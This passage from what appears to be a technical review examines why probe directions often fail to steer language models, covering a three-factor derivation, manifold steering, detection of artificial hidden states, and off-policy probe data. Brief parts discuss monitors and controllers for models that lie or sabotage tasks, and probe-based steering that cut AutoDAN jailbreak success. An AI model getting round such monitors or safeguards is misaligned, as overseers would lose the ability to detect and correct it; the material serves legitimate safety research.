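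The probe-based push had little effect at any layer, even though in the grid it changes the readings by exactly the desired amount. Making it as long as the learned push gave positive slopes at some layers, so its small size was part of the problem, but those layers weren't consistent across the two tasks. The learned push raised the preference for the better action more consistently, mainly in late layers. Neither the scrambled map nor the random direction reproduced this.

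In the final test, the software used the probe to find the highest-rated action at each decision, then used the learned map B to push the hidden state towards that action. These two steps could happen at different layers. For the 32-billion-parameter model in the shop, the software read the values at layer 36 and pushed at layer 51.

| Task | Model | Probe right, model wrong | Result without steering | Result with steering | Choices changed |
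|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen 7B | 58.3% | 0.14 | 0.30 | 24.2% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS 20B | 37.5% | 0.58 | 0.64 | 16.9% |
| Grid | Qwen 32B | 34.2% | 0.59 | 0.68 | 37.3% |
| Shop | Qwen 7B | 43.9% | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
| Shop | GPT-OSS 20B | 39.8% | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| Shop | Qwen 32B | 39.8% | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

The grid result is the share of maps solved, and the shop result is the average reward. All six results improved, but the grid figures come from only 100 maps, so gains of 6 and 9 maps could partly be luck. In the grid, the team also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the board with the highest-scored valid move, which may account for some of the gain. They compared steering over whole episodes only with no steering, so the evidence that the learned push works better than the probe direction comes only from the slopes.

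Steering also conveyed only part of the information the probe had decoded. The smaller Qwen model still failed on 70 of 100 maps, although the probe was right in almost every state. A program that carried out the move the probe ranked highest would probably have solved many more. Luo and colleagues did not do this because they wanted to study how steering affects the model's own decisions.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in GPT-OSS-20B, which had to fetch a key and open a door in a larger grid. A non-linear probe used the hidden states of up to 12 tokens at the end of the model's reasoning to predict how strongly its probabilities favoured one action. The rank correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular action to these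 hidden states produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal length. Replacing all of these hidden states with those from another decision redirected the model's action in 20.8% of cases.

The mismatch may partly explain the failure, since the probe measured how decided the model was, while the push was meant to change which action it took. Okcu and colleagues also caution that their result shows only that these pushes did not reliably control the action, not that the model leaves the information unused. The same caution applies to the title *Represented but Not Used*, because even if a push along one direction is weak, the model may still use the same information in some other way.

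### Three factors that determine the effect of a push

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive a formula that separates the possible reasons for a weak effect. It needs a measure of how strongly the output expresses a concept. They list the tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal, and add up their probabilities:

P = Σ rᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and rᵢ is 1 if the token is on the list and 0 otherwise.

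The model computes its probabilities from *logits*, which are scores zᵢ, one for each token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, pᵢ = e^(zᵢ)/Σe^(zⱼ). A small push v on the hidden state changes the logits by approximately

Δz ≈ Jv

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the numbers in the hidden state. It summarises everything the later layers do to a small change, and it is different for every text.

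Differentiating the softmax gives the effect on each probability:

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(Δzᵢ − m), with m = Σ pⱼΔzⱼ

The number m is the average change in the logits, weighted by probability. A token becomes more probable only if its logit rises by more than this average. Adding up the changes for the tokens on the list gives

ΔP ≈ Σ pᵢrᵢ(Δzᵢ − m)

This sum is the covariance between r and Δz over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance equals the product of the two standard deviations and the correlation, so

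ΔP ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. *Capacity* is how far the push spreads the logits apart. *Responsiveness* depends on how much probability the concept already has. *Alignment* is how well the logit changes match the list of tokens.

The Australian example shows how they combine. Suppose the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.55, "Canberra" 0.40 and all other tokens together 0.05, and "Canberra" is the only token on the list. The table shows four pushes, each of which raises certain logits by 1:

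| Logits raised by 1 | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Predicted change for "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 | +0.24 |
| "Canberra" and "Sydney" | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.19 | +0.02 |
| "Sydney" | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| All tokens | 0 | 0.49 | undefined | 0 |

The second push might come from a direction that represents Australian cities in general. A probe for that concept could be perfectly accurate, yet the push would barely make the correct city more likely. The last push has no effect on the output because it changes every logit by the same amount, and the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

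### How much probability the concept already has

Because every rᵢ is 0 or 1, the second factor has a simple form:

σ(r) = √(P(1 − P))

Responsiveness is highest, at 0.5, when the concept's tokens hold half the probability (P = 0.5). When they hold 0.1%, it is about 0.03, so the same push has about a sixteenth of the effect if the other two factors are unchanged. Responsiveness also falls as P approaches 1, because there is little probability left to gain.

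A probe can detect a concept equally well whether the corresponding token has a probability of 40% or 0.1%. But to raise that probability to 50%, the token's logit has to increase by 0.4 relative to the others in the first case and by 6.9 in the second.

Shafran and Geva tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral) on 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. They steered hidden states along mean-difference and random directions and recorded which tokens became more probable. At strengths that kept the text fluent, about 94.5% of the total increase in probability went to tokens that were already among the 2.5% most probable. Random directions gave the same pattern, so it depends mainly on the text, not the direction. This limit is loose, because 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is about 3,200 tokens.

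### How strongly the output responds to a direction

Capacity has a direct link to the side effect defined earlier. Let F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, the matrix of derivatives of the softmax, and let G = JᵀFJ. Then the capacity of v is √(vᵀGv), and a push of strength α changes the next-token probabilities by

KL ≈ ½α²vᵀGv

Shafran and Geva tested this prediction with 64 random directions at 14 strengths, and it closely matched the measured divergence. They also found that the sensitivity is effectively spread over a median of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the hidden state's dimensions. A probe may use all the dimensions, including the many in which a change of ordinary size barely affects the next token.

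Among directions of equal length, mean differences had 26% more capacity than ordinary linear probes, and the probes had 38% more than random directions. Low capacity is therefore a moderate handicap for probes on average. The figures for low-variance probe directions in the previous section are far more extreme.

Capacity measures every change in the output, including unwanted ones, so high capacity is not an advantage by itself. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at equal side effects, which made the directions' capacities on neutral text roughly equal. The best truthfulness probes still steered more weakly than the mean difference. Under the three-factor account, poor alignment must explain most of that shortfall.

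Two other papers use this sensitivity to choose a better push. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) consider the last layer, where only the output step remains. They argue that adding a probe's weights to a hidden state gives the least disruptive push only if equal steps in all directions change the output equally. Their method instead finds, among all hidden states with the desired probe score, the one that changes the next-token probabilities least. In one example with Gemma-3-4B, they tried to change verbs to the third person after the words "to build and". Adding the probe's weights shifted some probability to the unrelated token "to", while their method moved it from "maintain" to "maintains".

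*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to earlier layers and obtains the same matrix G there. The method starts with the concept's direction β at the end of the model and traces it back to the layer being changed, which gives q = Jᵀβ. The push that achieves a given change in the concept with the smallest KL divergence is proportional to G⁻¹q, with a small constant added to G so that the inverse exists. The formula resembles the probe's Σ⁻¹Δμ, but it replaces Σ, which measures how hidden states vary in the data, with G, which measures how the output responds to them.

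Wang and colleagues tested this on three changes of verb form in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. For the same change in the verb, the median disturbance of unrelated tokens under a mean-difference method was 1.4 to 2.2 times that under their method. Their method did better in about 70% of individual cases. The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers, and verb endings are a much simpler target than truthfulness.

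A change to the hidden state can also fade before it reaches the output. In *Stories in Space*, a 2026 paper on how models track concepts through a story, steering with probe weights at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. The change appeared at the steered layer, but probes at later layers showed that it faded within a few layers. When the researchers steered at a range of layers instead, the change lasted to the output. They suspect that later layers repair the disturbance.

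### How well the push fits the current text

Alignment depends on the text as much as on the direction. For each concept, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that promotes it most efficiently in each of eight neutral texts. In most models, a concept's best directions in different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. Different directions might still have similar effects, so they also applied the best direction from one text in another. The transferred direction had less than 10% of the alignment of the second text's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in late ones. A fixed steering vector therefore fits some texts well and others badly.

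The prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" illustrates this. Researchers added the mean difference for "green" at different positions in the prompt and measured how this push changed the probability that the next word is "green". They measured the same output for every position, so responsiveness is constant and only capacity and alignment vary. Capacity was highest at the last position, but alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green", seven positions before the end. As a result, the push had a 3.2 times larger first-order effect at the earlier word than at the last position.

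In the main experiment, which used 16,000 web texts, Shafran and Geva pushed hidden states along the mean difference for each concept and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. When only capacity was low, the concept's probability rose 84% less than when all three factors were high. Low responsiveness cut the effect by 95%, and with low alignment, a push towards the concept could make it less probable. When all three factors were low, the push had almost no effect.

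Some of this follows from the algebra, because a product must shrink when one of its factors does. But the formula holds only for very small pushes, and the experiment measured actual changes in the output. Having just one low factor was also common, occurring in 26% to 31% of the cases where each of the three factors fell in its top or bottom quarter.

The product of the factors can also help choose which positions in the text to steer. The researchers steered only a quarter of the positions and updated the selection for every new token. Choosing the positions with the highest product improved the combined score for concept and fluency by 44% on average over choosing at random, and helped in 19 of 20 model-layer combinations. This requires new derivatives for each token, which takes much more computation than adding a fixed vector.

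### Probes restricted to directions that affect the output

Shafran and Geva used this analysis to train a different kind of probe, which they call a *causal probe*. For each concept, they averaged G over the training texts, counting effects on the current token and up to seven later ones. They then trained a logistic probe with its weights restricted to the span of the 128 directions with the greatest capacity.

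Causal probes were compared with ordinary probes by using each to steer 50-token continuations of 16 neutral openings. A language model graded each text for fluency and for how clearly it expressed the concept, and the score was the harmonic mean of the two grades. Causal probes raised the median score by 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. The gain came mostly from clearer expression of the concept and was largest in early and middle layers. Median accuracy in detecting the concept fell from 93.8% with ordinary probes to 90.4% with causal probes.

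Much of what made the ordinary probes poor steering directions therefore contributed little to their accuracy. The restriction works somewhat like the ridge penalty in the previous section, which keeps the weights away from low-variance directions, but it is based on how the model responds rather than on the variance of the data. The two criteria can disagree because activations may vary a great deal along a direction that has no effect on the next token.

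Causal probes often performed only about as well as the mean difference, which needs no derivatives, so they are mainly useful to someone who wants one direction for both detection and steering. Restricting a probe to the 128 directions also addresses only capacity. The probe still uses the same direction for all texts, so it can be badly aligned in any particular one.

### A test through the model's own output step

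A test that is easier than computing J may show in advance whether steering is likely to work at a given layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step (normalisation, then multiplication by the output matrix) to a hidden state from an earlier layer. If the most probable token is the right answer, the information is already in a form that the output step can decode. The layer's output-projection accuracy is the share of prompts for which this happens.

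Billa compared output-projection accuracy with the accuracy of trained probes on Gemma-2-2B. The prompts, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," or "Paris is the capital of", had one-word answers. Logistic probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer. Output-projection accuracy was zero for the first 16 layers and rose sharply in the last third of the model. The effect of steering tracked output-projection accuracy. For sequences of days, months and letters, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the probability of the target word by 0.004. The largest increase, 0.350, came from steering at the layer with the highest output-projection accuracy.

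All these pushes used the mean difference, so the probe's weights cannot have caused the failure. The concept was readable in the early layers, but pushing there had no useful effect on the output. The contrast was smaller for arithmetic, where pushing at the layer the trained probe favoured gave an increase of 0.113, compared with 0.130 at the best layer.

Billa attributes the probes' high accuracy to the hidden state's 2,304 dimensions, in which a logistic regression can separate almost any two groups. This can't be the whole explanation, because cross-validation tests a probe on examples outside its training data. The early hidden states probably encode the prompt's words in a form that lets the probe infer the answer.

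Billa's third measurement helps to tell absent information from information in an unsuitable form. It uses a small non-linear network trained to correct the hidden state before the output step. If this network fails, the model has probably not represented the answer yet, and Billa expects no steering method to work at that layer. If the network succeeds but the plain output step fails, the information is present, but steering with the mean difference is unlikely to work. For the sequences, the network was already 91% accurate at layer 5. If the plain output step also succeeds, steering should work.

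The prediction held across 24 pairs of opposites, such as Europe and Asia or solid and liquid. In five models, the rank correlation between a pair's highest output-projection accuracy and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Pairs with an accuracy near zero inflate these correlations because they hardly respond to steering. Among pairs with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, in which steering failed to improve medical answers, relates that result to this framework.

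Even and odd numbers were an exception in Gemma, with an accuracy of 0.27 but a change in probability of less than 0.01 under steering. When Billa passed the steering direction through the output step, the word "odd" ranked only 13,440th among some 256,000 tokens, so the direction was a poor match for that word. For "he" and "she", Billa reports an accuracy of 0.50 and an effect of only 0.012, and argues that "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for an increase. The three-factor formula contradicts this explanation, because responsiveness is close to its maximum at a probability of 0.4. Another table in the same paper gives a largest effect of 0.151 for this pair, so it may not be an exception.

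### Where the accounts agree and where the formula stops

The output-projection test is close to a special case of the three-factor formula. It replaces J with the model's final output step, as if the later layers passed a push on unchanged. This is more accurate towards the end of the model, where few layers remain. It can be wrong in the middle, because later layers may convert a direction that doesn't affect the output step into one that does. Sadeghi and Becker changed models' preference for true answers with pushes slightly before the middle layer, so the lack of effect at the middle layer in Billa's factual tasks may not carry over to broader concepts.

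Across the studies, a probe's accuracy depends on the hidden states, while the effect of a push depends on the layers after them. Late layers also seem easiest to steer with a fixed rule. Luo and colleagues found that these layers responded most consistently to learned pushes, and Billa found the largest effects there. Shafran and Geva's measurements suggest that this is partly because the best direction for a concept varies less from text to text in late layers. None of the studies rules out that the models use the information the probes read.

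The three-factor formula is a first-order approximation, so it assumes that the slope at the current hidden state stays the same along the whole push. In the Australian example, raising the logit of "Canberra" by 1 brings its probability from 0.40 to 0.64, both by the formula and by exact calculation. For an increase of 5, the formula predicts an impossible probability of 1.6, while the true value is 0.99. For a rare token, the formula underestimates the change. Raising the logit by 1 turns a probability of 0.1% into 0.27%, but the formula predicts 0.2%. These errors come from the softmax alone, and in a real model the later layers add more because J also changes as the push grows.

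The formula also requires a list of tokens that express the concept. That requirement is reasonable for a colour or a refusal, but no fixed list of tokens expresses truth. "Canberra" is the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, so a researcher has to choose new tokens for each question, and needs to know the answer to do so.

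## What does an intervention do to the hidden states that the probe reads?

Adding a probe's own direction to a hidden state always raises the probe's score. Adding αw with positive α increases the sum w·h + b by α‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. This holds for any w, even one fitted to random labels, so a higher score after the intervention is not evidence that the text has become more truthful.

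The push can also make the score less reliable. A probe learns from hidden states that the model computed while processing ordinary text, and a large push can produce states far from all of them. The probe still returns a probability for those states, but its training data gives no evidence that the probability is accurate.

### The smallest push that reaches a target score

Let g be the probe's current logit, which is the sum w·h + b before the sigmoid. To reach a probability p₀, the logit must rise to g₀ = log(p₀/(1 − p₀)), so the push d has to satisfy w·d = g₀ − g. Among pushes of equal length, the one along w raises the logit most, by ‖w‖‖d‖. The shortest sufficient push is therefore

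d = (g₀ − g)w/‖w‖², with length (g₀ − g)/‖w‖

Suppose the current logit is −2, the weight vector has length 0.5 and the target probability is 0.9999. The target logit is log(9999), or 9.21, so the push has a length of 11.21/0.5 = 22.4. If natural hidden states have a standard deviation of 2 along the probe direction, the push moves the state by about 11 standard deviations. Less ambitious targets need much shorter pushes:

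| Target probability | Target logit | Length of the push | Standard deviations moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 22.4 | 11.2 |

Choosing a different direction can't reduce the last column. The distance in natural standard deviations, allowing for correlations between the numbers in the hidden state, is √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d). For any push that raises the logit by k, this distance is at least

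k/√(wᵀΣw)

which is the rise divided by the logit's own natural standard deviation. In the example that standard deviation is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so every push that reaches 0.9999 moves the state by at least 11.2 standard deviations. The push that achieves the minimum points along Σw, which for the Fisher discriminant is the mean difference.

The length of a push is a poor guide to how unusual the resulting state is. In the earlier two-number example, with the probe (1, −9), raising the score by 1 takes a push of length 0.11 along the probe direction or length 1 along the mean difference. The shorter push still moves the state slightly further relative to its natural variation (2.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.3), because the probe direction lies mostly along a coordinate that hardly varies.

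### Full control of the score and modest control of the text

The paper on *RAPTOR*, a logistic probe with a tuned penalty on large weights, tests this formula in a real model. At each of many layers, it gives the hidden state the shortest push that would bring that layer's probe to a probability of 0.9999, or 0.0001 when steering away from the concept. States that already meet the target get no push. The tests cover factual truth, hate speech, sarcasm and the sentiment of film reviews, with steering in both directions.

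The probes reached their targets in 100% of cases, which follows from the algebra. The median push length ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 across tests, but the longest push measured 249. The longest pushes were mostly in late layers. Smaller weights require longer pushes. If the weight vector has a length of 0.045, raising the logit by 11.2 takes a push of 249. A stronger penalty shrinks the weights, so it can lengthen the push even while it improves the direction. Whether 249 is extreme depends on how much hidden states vary at that layer.

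In a separate test of the generated text, the researchers steered a model towards a target sentiment on 100 neutral film-review prompts, with three random seeds each. A language model that did not know which method had produced each text first removed invalid outputs, then graded the rest from 1 to 10. The average grade for target sentiment was 1.74 without steering and 2.88 with it. A competing method for estimating the direction reached 2.14 with the same rule for the size of the push. The steered texts scored 7.9 for both quality and naturalness.

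The text therefore moved in the intended direction, but by about one point on a ten-point scale, while the probes' probabilities went almost to their limit. The average quality grades cover only the 160 of 300 cases that were valid under every condition. This selection favours higher grades, and the averages don't measure how often steering ruined a text completely.

### Straight pushes through a curved region

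Many researchers think long pushes can fail because natural hidden states lie close to a thin, curved surface, or *manifold*, within a much larger space. A straight push leaves this surface, just as a straight tunnel between two cities leaves the surface of the Earth.

Days of the week are a simple case. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the hidden states for questions with the same answer, and the seven averages formed a loop in calendar order. The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday falls inside the loop, where no question about weekdays produces a hidden state. If the loop were a perfect circle, that midpoint would be only 22% as far from the centre as the days are.

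The team fitted a smooth curve through the averages and moved the model's hidden state from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Moving along the curve shifted probability from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. Probability jumped between days that are not neighbours when the state moved in a straight line, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any day near the middle of that line.

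To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q was

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is 0 when they are identical. They added up the distance to the nearest point on the output curve over the whole path. The total was 0.34 for the curved path and 0.93 for the straight one with weekdays, and 5.21 and 13.49 with questions about people's ages. Across four tasks, the curved path stayed 2.8 times closer on average.

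They also ran the test in reverse, by searching for hidden states that would produce natural outputs at every step, without using the curve in the search. In all four tasks, the resulting paths resembled the curve more than the straight line did. This makes it less likely that the advantage came from how they fitted the curve.

Both paths start and end at the same averages, however, so the experiment shows that intermediate points on a straight line can be poor, not that a push of exactly the right length ends in a bad place. The method also requires a concept with a known order and enough examples of each value. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) finds the curved region without labels by using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, but truthfulness has no obvious equivalent of the weekday loop.

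In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested a direction made from probe weights. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with a mean between 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100. The model's predictions for the next number came to match the list's distribution. Linear probes identified the mean from the hidden state with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last.

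The researchers then tried to shift the model's predicted mean from 300 towards 700 by adding the difference between the probe weights for 700 and those for 300. The mean rose, but the predictions no longer had the right spread. Steering halfway along the mean difference, with a target of 500, also made the spread much too large. Following the curve of hidden states preserved the spread better. Changing the steering direction gradually, according to a family of probes, also kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

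A single direction was not enough because a probe's direction describes the curve only near the values it was trained on. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked on nearby pairs but became steadily worse on pairs further away.

### Telling natural states from artificial ones

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability 1, steering produces a hidden state that no prompt produces exactly, so in this strict sense it leaves the set of natural states. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible prompts are countable and reach only countably many points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points almost surely gives a point that no prompt reaches. Even a vector designed to produce a natural state at one token will almost surely fail to do so at the next.

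The theorem concerns exact matches, so it would still apply if every steered state lay a billionth of a unit from a natural one. Mishra and colleagues also tried, in real models, to recover token by token a prompt that would produce a matching state. The nearest candidates gave states well away from the steered ones and did not reproduce the steered answers.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) provide a practical way to recognise artificial hidden states. They generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural hidden states, passed both through some of the model's layers and measured how much each vector's length changed. Natural states usually grew moderately, while the artificial ones often shrank. At the best layer, this measurement alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.965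 in a Qwen model, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo.

The artificial vectors matched the natural ones in mean and covariance, the statistics that the Fisher discriminant uses. States can therefore have an ordinary mean and covariance and still produce an unusual response in the layers. But Finlayson and colleagues compared natural states with random vectors, whereas a steered state is a natural state shifted in a single direction. Their detector might not register a small shift.

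### How far effective pushes go

If steering worked by recreating the state the model would naturally reach, copying that state into the model should work at least as well. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this prediction with function vectors, which are steering directions made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads while the model performs a task.

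In one test, the prompt contained ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new English word. In a second version, the researchers shuffled the translations, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They tried to restore the correct answer on the shuffled prompt by changing the hidden state at its last token. They tested a Llama model on translation and a Qwen model on converting verbs from the present to the past tense.

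As a reference, they copied the hidden states from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and all later ones. This produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table gives the effect of changing only one layer, as a fraction of the reference effect on the preference for the right answer:

| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Natural state copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
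| Function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Other directions of the same length | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

The full-strength vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Vectors within the natural range of lengths had almost no effect. One likely reason is that the shuffled examples remain in the prompt, so later layers can read them again and override a small change at one token. In Llama the direction mattered as well as the length, but in Qwen three other structured directions worked slightly better than the function vector.

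These figures come from one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues selected because steering worked well there. They also found a case where an edit of natural size was enough. They trained language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one, including one bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then shifted the hidden state at this bit's token by the average difference, within a small subspace, between hidden states for the bit's two values, and left the written token unchanged.

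If the model used the edited value, it would apply the next move to the new bit. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces. Steering the first version with a function vector instead produced the desired next state in 64% of cases, but it changed the hidden states very differently. This change was 2.2 times as long as the targeted edit, and the median cosine similarity between the two was 0.25. At most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace that stored the bit. Similar behaviour can thus come from quite different hidden states.

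### Routes the model does not normally use

An edit can produce the right output without changing the information the model ordinarily uses. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). It arises when the edited direction combines a component that varies with the property but doesn't affect the output with another that could affect the output but is inactive on ordinary text.

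For example, suppose an input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x), and the model's output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number doesn't affect the output and the second is always 0, so x reaches the output only through the third. A probe along the direction (1, 1, 0) reads x perfectly, because the first number equals x and the second is 0.

Suppose we take the state for x = 1, which is (1, 0, 1), and replace its position along this direction with that of the state for x = 5. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The third number, the only one that normally affects the output, is still 1, so the edit changed the output only by setting the second number to 2, a value it never takes in ordinary use.

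A direction can pass two common tests, detecting a property and steering the output, even though the model does not compute its answer through it. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 models, in a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name and in factual recall. These directions are risky for controlling a model because steering through a normally inactive route may have other effects on untested prompts.

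Shih and colleagues looked for signs that function vectors affect a model by an unusual route. They added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it a few layers later. The task-specific effect disappeared, so the layers in between had not converted the added vector into a lasting representation of the task. In another test, they changed which labels counted as correct. The unsteered models adapted to the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse, and part of it remained tied to the old labels. The vector seems to have promoted particular words more than the general aim of answering correctly.

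### Why long pushes damage the text

A model's capability declines as interventions get stronger. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a Gemma model and a Qwen model, using pairs of answers that expressed opposite attitudes to the same question. It defines preference as the log-odds of the positive answer over the negative one. It measures capability, which it calls utility, as the log-odds of the two answers' combined probability. If the combined probability falls, the model has shifted probability to other text, which may be incoherent or off topic.

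Preference at first grew almost in proportion to steering strength, then leveled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Scaling up small changes to the model's weights, instead of adding a vector, produced the same pattern, so it is not specific to steering.

Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to hidden states leaving the region that later layers can process. They assume that a state's validity decreases with its distance from this region, and they derive curves for preference and utility from that assumption. The curves fit closely, with an R² above 0.95 in most settings, but this is weak support for the explanation because the utility curve has eight adjustable parameters and they inferred the distance from the fit instead of measuring it. Their utility measure also penalises fluent answers that differ from both reference answers.

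A simpler mechanism probably contributes. Layers in most current language models rescale the hidden state to a standard length before they process it. If a push is at right angles to h and r times as long, the cosine similarity between the old and new states is

1/√(1 + r²)

This is 0.98 for r = 0.2, 0.71 for r = 1 and 0.10 for r = 10. After a push ten times as long as the hidden state, the layers receive nearly the same input whatever the text was about. Such a push would harm the text even if natural states did not lie on a curved surface. Finlayson and colleagues found the same limit in exploratory tests, where blocks of layers added an almost constant vector to very long hidden states.

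### Pushes that leave the region and still work

Leaving the natural region does not by itself explain why steering fails. In Shih and colleagues' experiments, function vectors far beyond the natural scale worked, while natural-sized pushes failed. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with grids and shopping sites, the smallest push that gave the probe its target reading also had little effect.

Later layers may undo some of the damage. When Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial states into a model, the states behaved more and more like natural ones as they passed through later layers. The team describes the space of hidden states as a set of *basins*, regions that the layers pull nearby states towards. On this account, steering succeeds if it moves a state across a boundary into the right basin, and the layers then correct much of the remaining error.

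For refusals in Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found one basin for refusing and another for complying. Pushing the hidden state at a single token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. They also used the basins to choose how strongly to push each hidden state when steering from English to Chinese. This produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than using a fixed strength. The best push may therefore be neither the shortest nor the one that maximises a probe's score.

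Error correction also makes control harder, because layers that return a disturbed state to its original basin will cancel an intervention that is too weak. This may be why small interventions often have no visible effect and larger ones take effect suddenly.

Directions built from probe weights can work too. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harmful content in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and extracted the main direction their weights shared. They subtracted this direction from the outputs of attention layers, then rescaled each result to its original length. On 100 harmful prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 89% to 100% at the best setting. The success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method for writing prompts that bypass safeguards, fell from 94% to 50%.

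A garbled answer could also count as safe, so Shah and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama's accuracy fell somewhat as the steering got stronger. A Qwen model's accuracy stayed roughly the same, but steering did not eliminate its harmful answers. The Llama probes averaged only 65% accuracy on data from other sources. Refusal was already part of both models' behaviour, so it was probably easier to trigger than a correct answer to a question the model gets wrong.

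Rescaling the steered state to its original length, as Shah and colleagues did, limits one kind of departure from natural states. Capping the push or adjusting it at every token can limit others. None of these measures makes the steered state's probe score trustworthy, because the push has changed the number the probe computes. Retraining the probe on steered states can help with unfamiliar inputs, but the new labels have to come from the text the steered model writes.

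## Does it matter whose text the probe was trained on?

A hidden state depends on all the text before it, so a probe's training data depends on who wrote that text. For a truthfulness probe that will control a model's answers, the training states can come from three sources:

- The model reads answers by people, scripts or other models.
- The model writes its own answers while nothing acts on them.
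- The model writes answers while the controller is running.

The first source is *off-policy*, because the text does not come from the system on which the probe will be used. The second is *on-policy* for a monitor, which only reads the model's ordinary output, but off-policy for a controller, which changes what the model writes. For example, a model that has written "The capital of Australia is Sydney" might ordinarily go on to describe Sydney's harbour, but under control it might add "or rather Canberra". The model's ordinary text may contain hardly any such corrections. Only the third source contains them as often as they occur under control.

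The type of controller matters too. Guided decoding can lead to text the model would rarely have written on its own, but an ordinary prompt could still produce each of the hidden states. Steering can also push the hidden states outside their natural range.

Researchers often use the first source because models seldom lie or sabotage a task unprompted, and because the same labelled transcripts can be used for many models.

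### How hidden states differ on a model's own text

If a model gives the next token a probability of p, the *surprise* of that token is −log p. When the model samples the token itself, the average surprise equals the entropy of its predictions, −Σ p log p. When another writer chooses tokens with probabilities q, the average surprise is

−Σ q log p = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

where H(q) is the entropy of the other writer's choices. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Its own choices have an average surprise of 0.33, while those of a writer who picks each token half the time have 1.20. Unless the other writer is very predictable, text by others therefore contains more tokens that the model considered unlikely.

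Chat models respond differently to their own text than to other models' text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all five sets of answers. Each model's next-token predictions had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. A Llama model without chat training showed no gap.

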